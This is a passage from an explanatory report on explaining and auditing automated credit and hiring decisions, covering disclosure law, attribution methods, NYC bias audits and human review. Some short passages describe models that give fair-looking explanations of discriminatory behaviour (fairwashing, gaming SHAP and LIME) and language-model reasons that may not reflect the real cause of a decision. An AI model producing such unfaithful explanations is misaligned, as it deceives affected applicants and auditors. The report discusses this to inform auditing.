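Employers have much less freedom to do this. The 1991 law that wrote disparate impact into Title VII also bans them from using different cut-off scores for employment-related tests, or otherwise adjusting the results, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The group-specific cut-offs that Narla tested would therefore almost certainly be unlawful for a US employer if the groups were races or sexes, whatever happens to the June 2026 opinion.

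Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) reports that the EEOC withdrew its guidelines on wider affirmative action plans with effect from 6 July 2026. Employers can no longer defend a preference by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out that two Supreme Court decisions permitting some voluntary plans, from 1979 and 1987, still stand. Both decisions, however, came before the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores.

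A lender that required a score of 650 from white applicants and 620 from black applicants would also be treating applicants differently by race. Federal credit law forbade this before the 2026 changes and still does. The main exception was for special purpose credit programmes, which lenders can design for groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. Under the new Regulation B, for-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programmes.

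US law can require an employer to change a test for an individual applicant whose disability would otherwise distort the result, for example by providing accurate captions in a video interview. The employer then needs to know about the disability to treat the applicant fairly.

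## Explaining a refusal to the person refused

Comparing groups helps an organisation judge its model, but a refused applicant wants to know why she was refused. If the model is a simple scorecard, the lender can see, for example, that she lost 30 points for a high card balance and 10 for a short time in her job. A complex model has no such list of points, so the lender has to use a separate method to work out the reasons, and different methods can give different reasons for the same refusal.

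### Two ways to find a reason

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10%. An applicant owes $9,000 on her credit cards and has been in her job for four months. The typical applicant owes $2,000 and has been in the same job for three years. With everything else held fixed, the model predicts these risks:

| | Three years in job | Four months in job |
|---|---|---|
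| Owes $2,000 | 4% | 6% |
| Owes $9,000 | 9% | 16% |

Her risk is 16%, which is 12 points above that of the typical applicant. Feature attribution divides those 12 points among the inputs. If the lender starts with the typical applicant and changes the card balance first, the balance adds five points and the job then adds seven. If it changes the job first, the job adds two points and the balance adds ten. The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, is an input's average contribution over every possible order:

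- card balance: (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5 points
- time in job: (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5 points

The two values add up to 12, and the lender would give the card balance as the main reason. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million combinations to check, so widely used software such as SHAP usually estimates the values.

The main reason for the refusal also depends on whom the lender compares her with. Suppose applicants who only just pass typically owe $9,000 but have spent three years in their jobs, which gives them a risk of 9%. Compared with them, her balance contributes nothing and her time in her job accounts for all seven points of the difference, so it becomes the main reason. The official commentary to Regulation B accepts both comparisons for credit scoring systems.

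A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. The software alters the applicant's details until her predicted risk falls to the lender's cut-off of 10%. It might find that she would have been approved with either a card balance of $6,000 or two years in her job. Counterfactuals are often more useful than attributions to someone who plans to apply again, although the lender may have changed its model or cut-off by then.

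Neither method can establish whether an input should count. A language model can write a fluent reason for any decision, but that reason is itself generated text and may not match what influenced the decision.

### What US lenders and employers must disclose

A US lender that refuses an application must normally, within 30 days, either give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. Telling her that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

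The CFPB applied this duty to complex models in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that lenders must give specific reasons even when their model makes those reasons hard to identify. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that a lender could rely on the checklist in the official sample forms only if the reasons it ticked were specific and the principal ones. By the state's account, Earnest's staff chose wrong reasons from an incomplete menu and so failed to meet that standard.

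The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders lost the agency's advice on complex models, but the statute still requires them to give reasons. The commentary to Regulation B, as quoted by CDIA, a trade association for credit bureaus, also requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons, even if an applicant cannot see how they relate to creditworthiness. A lender that refuses people because of the college they attended therefore cannot give a more familiar reason instead.

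Federal law does not give rejected job applicants a general right to reasons. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), an employer that rejects an applicant partly because of a consumer report, such as a background check, must tell them so and name the company that supplied the report. The employer does not have to explain how it weighed the report. Some states are adding their own duties. Colorado's new disclosure law, for example, takes effect in January 2027.

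### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In the EU, the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading case on what this means is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman, referred to as CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and concluded that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

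In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not allow her to understand how it had reached her score. The ruling became final, but the company sent her nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, so CK went to court again.

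The Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation. The Vienna court had reason to be suspicious, because the information Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK indicated that her credit standing was very good, yet the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The court feared that companies could give false explanations if nobody could check them.

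The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The company must do this even if its system is complex, but it cannot simply provide a formula or describe every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual. It also held that if the actual assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to CK, the company must explain how it arrived at the actual one.

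The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to their data whenever this would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's in the particular case and may let her see all, part or none of it. However, the company cannot use secrecy to justify telling her nothing at all. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

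The judgment left the Vienna court to decide exactly what CK should receive. Under the judgment, an applicant may also receive a short, clear explanation without the formula she would need to verify it, which leaves her dependent on others to check it.

### Secrecy and gaming

The Austrian case shows that much of the conflict between explanation and secrecy is avoidable, because competitors seldom want the information that helps an applicant. FICO, for example, publishes the approximate weight of each category in its credit score, such as payment history, but keeps the formula secret.

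Large numbers of explanations can still leak information about the model. Each counterfactual reveals one point on the boundary between approval and refusal, such as the balance of $6,000 with four months in the job in the worked example. A competitor that collected thousands of these points could copy much of the model. The risk is serious for a website that gives anyone unlimited instant answers, but much smaller for a lender that writes once to each real applicant.

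Lenders and employers also fear that applicants will use explanations to game the system. Whether this matters depends on the input. If the applicant pays off $3,000 of card debt because of her refusal letter, she has probably become a safer borrower. She could lie about how long she has been in her job, but the lender can check with her employer.

The danger is greater for an input that predicts default but is easy to change, such as browsing in incognito mode. Suppose 20% of applicants browse this way and 15% of them default, compared with 5% of the rest. If the lender reveals the input, everyone will switch to normal browsing. Their risk of default will not change, but the lender will see only one group, with a default rate of 7%, and can no longer use browsing mode to identify the riskier applicants. However, the lender would also have struggled to defend that input to a customer. Signs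 of identity fraud are a better case for secrecy, since revealing them would help criminals avoid detection.

Secrecy does not prevent gaming in hiring either. Applicants already tailor their CVs to the advertisement and rewrite them with language models. If an employer keeps its criteria secret, people with good contacts or paid advisers are the most likely to guess them, so publishing the criteria may make the competition fairer.

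### Whether simpler models predict worse

A deployer could avoid choosing between explanation methods by using a model that people can read directly, such as a scorecard. The usual objection is that simple models are less accurate.

In the worked example, a high balance and a new job together add five points more risk than the sum of their separate effects. A formula that only adds a penalty for each would lose accuracy, because it must underestimate the risk for people with both problems or overestimate it for people with one. The size of the loss depends on how many applicants have both. The developer could correct the error and keep the formula readable by adding another penalty for having both.

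In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that complex models often have no significant advantage over simple ones when the inputs are well organised and meaningful, as credit records are. Results from lending are mixed. Albanesi and Vamossy's machine-learning model clearly beat a conventional credit score, but Blattner and Nelson's algorithms did not. Neither comparison is a direct test of Rudin's claim, because a commercial score may not be the best simple model a lender could build from the same data.

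A lender can find out whether a complex model predicts better than a simple one by training both on its own records and testing them on later borrowers. If the difference is small, the lender has little reason to choose the model that is harder to explain. If the complex model is much better, refusing to use it would also harm people, especially those with little credit history whom the simple model would wrongly reject. Language models that read CVs are harder to replace because a scorecard cannot read free text, but an employer can have the model extract facts such as years of experience and then score those facts with a readable formula.

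### A true reason can hide a group pattern

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. The lender refuses 100 people in group A and 300 in group B, all because they have not been in their jobs long enough, and sends each of them a letter giving that true reason. The approval rates are 90% and 70%, so the impact ratio is 0.78, but no applicant could learn this from her own letter.

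The letter also does not show how the lender treated other applicants with the same problem. If an underwriter waived the rule for applicants from group A, the reason given to a refused applicant from group B would still be accurate. She also could not tell from the letter whether another model would have predicted default equally well without using time in the job.

The lender, or a regulator with access to its files, can find the pattern by counting how often each group received each reason. Here, 30% of group B received the same reason, compared with 10% of group A, so the input behind that reason is the one to investigate. Outsiders can make this comparison for mortgages, because federal data include reasons for refusal alongside applicants' race, but they cannot make it for most other loans or for jobs.

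### Explanations that make an unfair model look fair

An explanation can also mislead, most simply when the organisation chooses which of several true statements to include. Suppose the model in the worked example also used the applicant's neighbourhood, and would have approved her with the same debts and job if she had lived across town. The lender could truthfully tell her only about her card balance, and she would not learn that her address had mattered. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites experiments in which people could often pick a counterfactual that left out sensitive traits.

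Standard tools can also report harmless reasons for a discriminatory model's decisions. SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, work by altering an applicant's details and observing how the predictions change. Many of the altered applications describe people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 15 years in the same job. A model can therefore behave differently on these artificial cases than on real applicants. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which both tools consistently gave fair-looking explanations of a discriminatory model.

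The survey also covers "fairwashing", in which an organisation presents a second model that makes nearly the same predictions as the real one but appears to use fair reasons. Later work proved that this remains possible even when the real model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations instead of inspecting the model. An auditor can check whether the second model matches the real one less closely for some groups, which may be a sign of fairwashing. But no imperfect copy will be equally close for every group, so the check cannot be conclusive.

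*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) turns one of the earlier attacks into a test for explanation methods. It uses models that base their predictions on a protected trait and checks whether the explanation still identifies that trait as the most important input. Its example is a diabetes prediction model whose explanations point to ordinary medical inputs, although its predictions depend on traits such as race or gender.

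These experiments show that deception is possible, not that lenders or employers practise it. They matter most for auditors, who should not accept a vendor's explanations as proof of fairness. An auditor can instead compare actual decisions by group and test the deployed model directly. Honest deployers can also set a rule in advance for choosing explanations, so that staff cannot pick the most convenient one.

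### The Apple Card inquiry

A fair decision can also look discriminatory when nobody explains it. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card had 20 times the credit limit of his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, described a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Customer service staff could not give a satisfactory reason for the difference, and many people concluded that the algorithm was biased against women.

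The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. The department examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. The bank could identify lawful reasons for the decisions people had complained about, such as credit scores, debts and missed payments. Many couples had assumed that sharing their finances would give them the same credit limit, but the bank assessed each spouse's own income and credit record.

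The Department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Giving applicants a specific reason at the start would probably have answered many of the complaints. It could not have shown that the bank treated women and men alike, because that required an analysis of all the applicants. The finding also concerned whether the bank had broken the law. If a woman's credit record was thin because the family's accounts had always been in her husband's name, a lender could lawfully give her a lower limit, which would still perpetuate an old disadvantage.

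### Applicant scores as consumer reports

A lawsuit against Eightfold, a hiring software vendor, could give US job applicants some of the access that borrowers have to their credit records. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed it in a California state court on 20 January 2026. In the complaint, *Kistler et al v. Eightfold AI Inc*, they allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from the internet and other sources, scores their "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5, and sells the results to employers. They also allege that applicants often do not know that Eightfold is involved, and cannot see or correct the information it holds about them.

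The plaintiffs argue that the scores are consumer reports under the FCRA, so they do not have to prove that the scores are biased. Congress passed the Act in 1970 partly because people were losing jobs because of secret files. Its definition of a consumer report covers information about a person's character or "personal characteristics" that a consumer reporting agency supplies for use in decisions on credit, insurance or employment. An agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information for others. If Eightfold is one, it must let people see their files and dispute errors. An employer would need an applicant's permission before obtaining a report, and would have to give her a copy before rejecting her because of it.

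Eightfold argues that it makes software that employers use internally, and that the Act does not cover software that analyses what applicants provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It also denies collecting data from social media, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* reports. This factual dispute matters because a program that only compares a CV with a job description resembles an employer's own filing system, while one that adds outside information resembles a background check.

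Earlier authority is mixed. In 2024 the CFPB advised that a vendor could be a consumer reporting agency if it used data from other sources to score workers, but it withdrew that advice in May 2025 along with the circulars on credit. In 2015 a federal court in California held that LinkedIn's lists of possible references for job candidates were not consumer reports, as the law firm Mintz (2015) describes. The comparison with Eightfold is imperfect, because LinkedIn's lists helped employers find people who had worked with a candidate, whereas Eightfold's scores evaluate the candidate. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), an opinion article, argues that courts should not stretch an old statute to cover new software and should leave any gap to legislators.

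Eightfold moved the case to federal court and asked the court to dismiss it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled by early September, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). According to the National Law Review, the Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. A class of one million applicants could claim between $100 million and $1 billion.

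Even if the plaintiffs win, applicants may not learn why they received a particular score. The Act lets agencies leave risk scores and similar predictions out of the files they show people, although the copy an employer must provide would presumably include the score. An applicant could correct a wrong job title or add a missing qualification. But if her record were accurate and she scored 2 out of 5, the Act would not require anyone to explain why.

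## Published bias audits: New York City's law in practice

Published figures for all applicants can reveal group patterns that individual refusal letters do not show. New York City was the first place to require such figures for commercial hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

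### What the law requires

The law covers tools that score, classify or recommend people who have applied for a particular job or are up for promotion. It does not cover searching a database of CVs for people to invite to apply. A computer must have chosen at least some of the inputs and their weights, so the law does not cover a scorecard if staff set its points by hand.

The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under DCWP's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in its decision and two other factors 30% each needs an audit. If it cuts the score's weight to 30% and raises one of the other factors to 40%, it no longer needs one, although the tool is the same.

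The employer is responsible for the audit, though the vendor may arrange it. The auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. Auditors need no licence or official approval. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

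The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use. An employer may rely on other employers' records if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which can be invented. DCWP has not defined "statistically significant". Auditors may not estimate race or sex from names and addresses, a method lenders use. If someone did not state their race or sex, the auditor counts that person as "unknown".

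The employer must publish the audit's date and data source, each group's size, selection rate and impact ratio, and the number of people whose group is unknown. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on its website is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

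The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, as is each missing notice. A poor impact ratio is not a violation, and the employer does not have to act on it under this law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

### A sample audit

DCWP's rules include a sample audit of a tool that screens CVs. The auditor calculates impact ratios separately by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. These are some of the results:

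| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The ratio in the last row is the only one of the full audit's 23 that falls below the four-fifths threshold. It would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of the 17 women. Because such small numbers are unreliable, an auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up under 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the group's size and selection rate. The smallest groups may therefore never have a published ratio.

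The sample also misstates the ratio for Hispanic applicants as 0.97. Its figures for Hispanic men and women add up to 172 selected out of 395, which makes the ratio 0.84.

Many tools produce scores instead of decisions. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, which can hide a larger gap higher up the scale. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and their averages are 0.2 standard deviations apart. About 54% of the first group and 46% of the second score above the median, so the published ratio is 0.85. If the employer interviews only people who score as well as the top 10% of the first group, it will interview 6.9% of the second, and the ratio of interview rates will be 0.69.

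A second sample in the rules covers a tool that scores "culture fit". White applicants have a ratio of 0.58 and Asian women 0.33. An employer that published those figures could keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

### Very few audits to find

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers recorded 18 employers with published audits and 13 with notices, including 11 with both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice.

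Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants. Even so, a job seeker would have had similar difficulty. The students often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages.

An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law. It may also use no automated tool for hiring or promotion, have decided that its tool is outside the law's scope, or have put the audit where outsiders cannot find it. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart, so they can count the employers that have complied but not those that have failed to. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

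### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, though none of these ratios came from a comparison by sex alone.

This does not necessarily conflict with the earlier study, in which only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8, because that study counted individual ratios, not audits with at least one low ratio. If each of the 23 ratios in a full audit had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one that did.

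Missing data makes the ratios less reliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknowns far outnumbered everyone else. The city's sample audit has 250 unknowns. If 38 of them were black, in line with the share among other applicants, and the tool rejected all 38, the ratio for black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues made similar calculations for the real audits and found that 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if the unknowns had the same demographic mix as the other applicants. The figure was 70% if all the unknowns in an audit could belong to any one group. These are worst cases, so they show that some audits establish little, but not that the tools are biased.

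Three quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, which would produce roughly equal rates between groups however biased the tool was. Historical data can also mislead, because the figures may come mostly from other employers. Several companies using tools from the vendor HireVue posted results that appeared to come from the same analysis, and readers often could not tell how much of the data was the employer's own.

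Some auditors also state whether a tool passed. One declared that tools had "passed" even where race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The law's independence test excludes auditors who own shares in the client but allows those who hope the client will hire them again the next year. Gerchick and colleagues suggest licensing auditors and preventing companies from shopping around for a favourable opinion.

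### Weak enforcement, and signs of change

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law. His team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how DCWP handled complaints. A summary of the audit reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) adds that DCWP had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit.

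Wright and colleagues describe enforcement as dependent on complaints. Complaints are a poor way to find employers who stay silent, because applicants who do not know about a tool have no reason to complain about it.

DCWP promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI carries out bias audits under the law, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. In 2026 DCWP gained a new commissioner, more staff and a division for data analysis. In its November 2026 alert *Don’t Try This in New York City*, the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. There appear to be no news reports of a fine under Local Law 144 up to early December 2026, though DCWP could have issued one without publicity.

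### Why silence can be the cheaper choice

An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 gives a rejected applicant evidence for the first step of a disparate impact claim. If the employer instead publishes nothing, it risks a fine, which Wright and colleagues put at no more than $547,500 a year.

If the employer thinks there is a 2% chance that the city will impose that maximum, the expected cost of not publishing is about $11,000. If publishing would raise its chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit by one percentage point, the expected cost of publishing is $50,000. With these figures, publishing is cheaper only if the chance of the maximum fine is above about 9%. The federal retreat from disparate impact may reduce the expected cost of publishing, but applicants can still sue.

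The law's supporters hoped that employers would instead fix or drop a biased tool. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. Others may be hiding bad results. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below the four-fifths threshold. This is only testimony, but it suggests that the published audits may show better results than average.

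An employer can also have its lawyers commission a private test before the official audit. Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer, may then keep the results out of court. The employer can find and correct a problem without applicants or the public learning of it. Privilege would not normally cover the applicant records themselves, so someone who sued could request them and pay for a new analysis.

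### Possible remedies

Wright and colleagues suggest that a safe harbour, which would legally protect employers that publish honest audits, would remove much of the reason to hide them. But it would also take evidence away from people whom a biased tool had rejected. A narrower version could protect employers only for a fixed period while they corrected the problem.

The city could instead let employers submit their results to a regulator in confidence. Employers would have less to fear from testing, and the regulator could compare tools across companies. But applicants and journalists would have to trust the regulator to act, and the Comptroller's findings give them reason to doubt that it would. By contrast, Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit before using a tool, and the regulator to publish all audits in one place.

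Standard test data, such as a fixed set of invented CVs, would make tools easier to compare and avoid the problem of missing demographic data. But it would not show how a tool treats an employer's real applicants at the cut-off the employer uses, and vendors could tune their products to the test. The experiments with language models also showed that the design of a test can change its result.

Wright and colleagues also propose a minimum impact ratio. This would give the audits consequences but turn a crude rule of thumb into a legal limit, and employers might adjust scores by race or sex to meet it, which federal law forbids. Their proposal to cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives it, would do more to end null compliance. The main drawback is that employers would have to pay for audits of tools that barely affect their decisions.

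### What an impact ratio leaves out

The law does not require audits to cover age, disability or pregnancy, and few audits go beyond the required categories. Disability would be hard to add because many applicants would not want to disclose it and a single category would combine people affected by a tool in very different ways. Employers could record age more easily.

The law also does not require evidence that a tool's scores predict job performance. A tool that picked applicants at random would do well in a bias audit, as it would in a name-swap test.

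The audits also do not report error rates. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 50 of whom would do the job well. A tool selects 40 people from each group, so the impact ratio is 1.00. Of the 40 selected, 35 would do the job well in the first group, but only 20 in the second. A good applicant therefore has a 70% chance of selection in the first group and a 40% chance in the second, where the tool is no better than random selection. An auditor could rarely detect this difference, because employers have no performance records for the people they reject.

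An applicant who reads that a tool has a ratio of 0.75 cannot tell whether the employer's recruiters would do better or worse, because no law makes employers publish the same figures for human reviewers. Wright and colleagues recommend requiring employers to publish these too.

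## Human review of automated recommendations

A bias audit examines a tool's output, but in many organisations a person reviews that output before the organisation hires, dismisses or refuses anyone. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

A reviewer can consider facts the developer never foresaw, such as the illness behind a missed shift, and can respond when someone objects. The GDPR also encourages review by restricting decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, the review must be more than a token check, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

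### What a reviewer needs to catch a mistake

Suppose the retail chain's software misreads the dates on a CV and credits an applicant with one year of experience instead of six. She scores 58, and the cut-off is 60. A recruiter who looks only at people above the cut-off will never see her application. This kind of review can correct false positives but not false negatives.

A recruiter who does see her application needs to read the CV itself, because the score and any summary by the same software may contain the same mistake. If 1,000 people apply and a proper check takes four minutes, checking everyone takes about 67 hours, and the chain bought the software to save those hours. The recruiter also needs the authority to advance her without being marked down for disagreeing with the system. The recruiter should record the override and the reason for it, or the vendor will not learn about the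 fault and the software will misread the next CV with the same layout.

The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It sets no minimum time for reviewing each case.

### Reviewers who follow biased advice

Wilson and colleagues tested whether reviewers correct a biased system. They recruited 575 US adults online to act as recruiters and obtained usable data from 528. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were black, Hispanic or Asian men, with names and club memberships that indicated their race. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who rejected the fifth therefore had to choose two candidates from one racial group and one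 from the other.

Participants first chose without advice, and then with simulated AI recommendations. Some recommendations were neutral. Others were moderately biased, at rates based on real embedding models, or severely biased, recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers analysed 1,526 scenarios covering 16 occupations. The table shows their estimates for the high-paid ones:

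| Type of advice | Advice favours white candidates | Participants favour white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no clear racial preference when they had no advice. When the advice was biased, they followed it up to about 90% of the time, whichever racial group it favoured. For low-paid jobs, they followed severely biased advice about 85% of the time.

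The 90% is the share of scenarios in which the favoured group received two of the three places. Accepting both severely biased recommendations automatically produced that result. The candidates were equally good, so following the advice did not mean choosing a worse one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a system's bias can pass through a reviewer who has no strong reason to disagree, but it does not show how often reviewers would accept a clearly worse candidate. The participants were not professional recruiters, and no real jobs depended on their choices.

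Little reduced the effect. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that measures how readily people link racial groups with high or low status. They were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the racial stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. This result also measures how participants matched race to jobs, so it does not show that they resisted the advice.

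Distrusting the advice only partly protected participants from its bias. For high-paid jobs, even participants who considered the advice poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates when the advice was severely biased against those candidates. Participants' hiring experience and familiarity with AI made no significant difference. These comparisons were exploratory, but they give reason to doubt that a warning to "use your judgement" is enough.

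### Recruiters who feel in control

Between September and December 2025, Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals who used generative AI (*Resume-ing Control*, 2026). Most said that they alone made the hiring decisions and that the software helped with low-level tasks. But they also described using it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise CVs and interviews. The software had therefore influenced what counted as a good candidate and which facts the recruiters saw before they made a decision.

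Some recruiters rarely checked the AI's work. One moved the 15% of applicants whom an AI agent had approved to the next stage "almost blindly", but still felt in control because "I am still the responsible one". Another passed AI summaries of interviews to hiring managers, and said that people very seldom went back to the transcripts. If a summary leaves out an applicant's best answer, a manager who reads only the summary won't know about it.

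Several recruiters' companies were pressing them to use the tools. Surati and colleagues also found signs that recruiters, particularly junior ones, were losing their own assessment skills. A reviewer who has rarely assessed applicants unaided is poorly prepared to notice a bad assessment. The researchers contacted 560 people to find most of their participants and did not measure the quality of any decision, so the interviews cannot show how common these habits are or how much harm they do.

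### Reviewers who add bias of their own

The same interviews point to the opposite risk. Recruiters who no longer trusted polished, machine-written CVs said they fell back on gut instinct and "culture fit", and one acknowledged that this left a lot of room for bias.

Suppose 200 people apply from each of two groups and a system recommends 100 from each for interview, so its impact ratio is 1.00. A recruiter turns down ten recommended applicants from group A and 20 from group B. The recruiter also adds 20 applicants the system had rejected from group A, but only five from group B. Group A ends up with 110 interviews and group B with 85, a ratio of 0.77. The recruiter changed only about one in seven of the system's decisions, and a bias audit of the system's recommendations would still show a ratio of 1.00.

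Overrides can improve decisions if reviewers have information that the system lacks. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst), but managers could hire a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Managers who did this more often hired workers who left sooner. Their overrides therefore seem to have reflected mistakes or personal preferences more than useful knowledge. The main results do not concern race or sex, so they are evidence of poor judgement but not necessarily of discrimination.

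Mortgage lending offers a more direct test for racial bias, because many lenders first put applications through an automated underwriting system that does not use race. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2022), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, compared those systems' recommendations with lenders' final decisions. Differences in recorded risk explained most of the racial gaps in refusals. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, and at least part of it reflected risks that the researchers could not observe directly. Any bias that loan officers added was therefore small on average, though an individual lender could be much more biased. Massachusetts made allegations of that kind about Earnest's underwriters.

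The clearest evidence of unequal overrides comes from the courts. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examined bail decisions in Kentucky, where the recommended default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores was release without a cash payment. Judges overrode that default more often for black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

### Whether explanations help the reviewer

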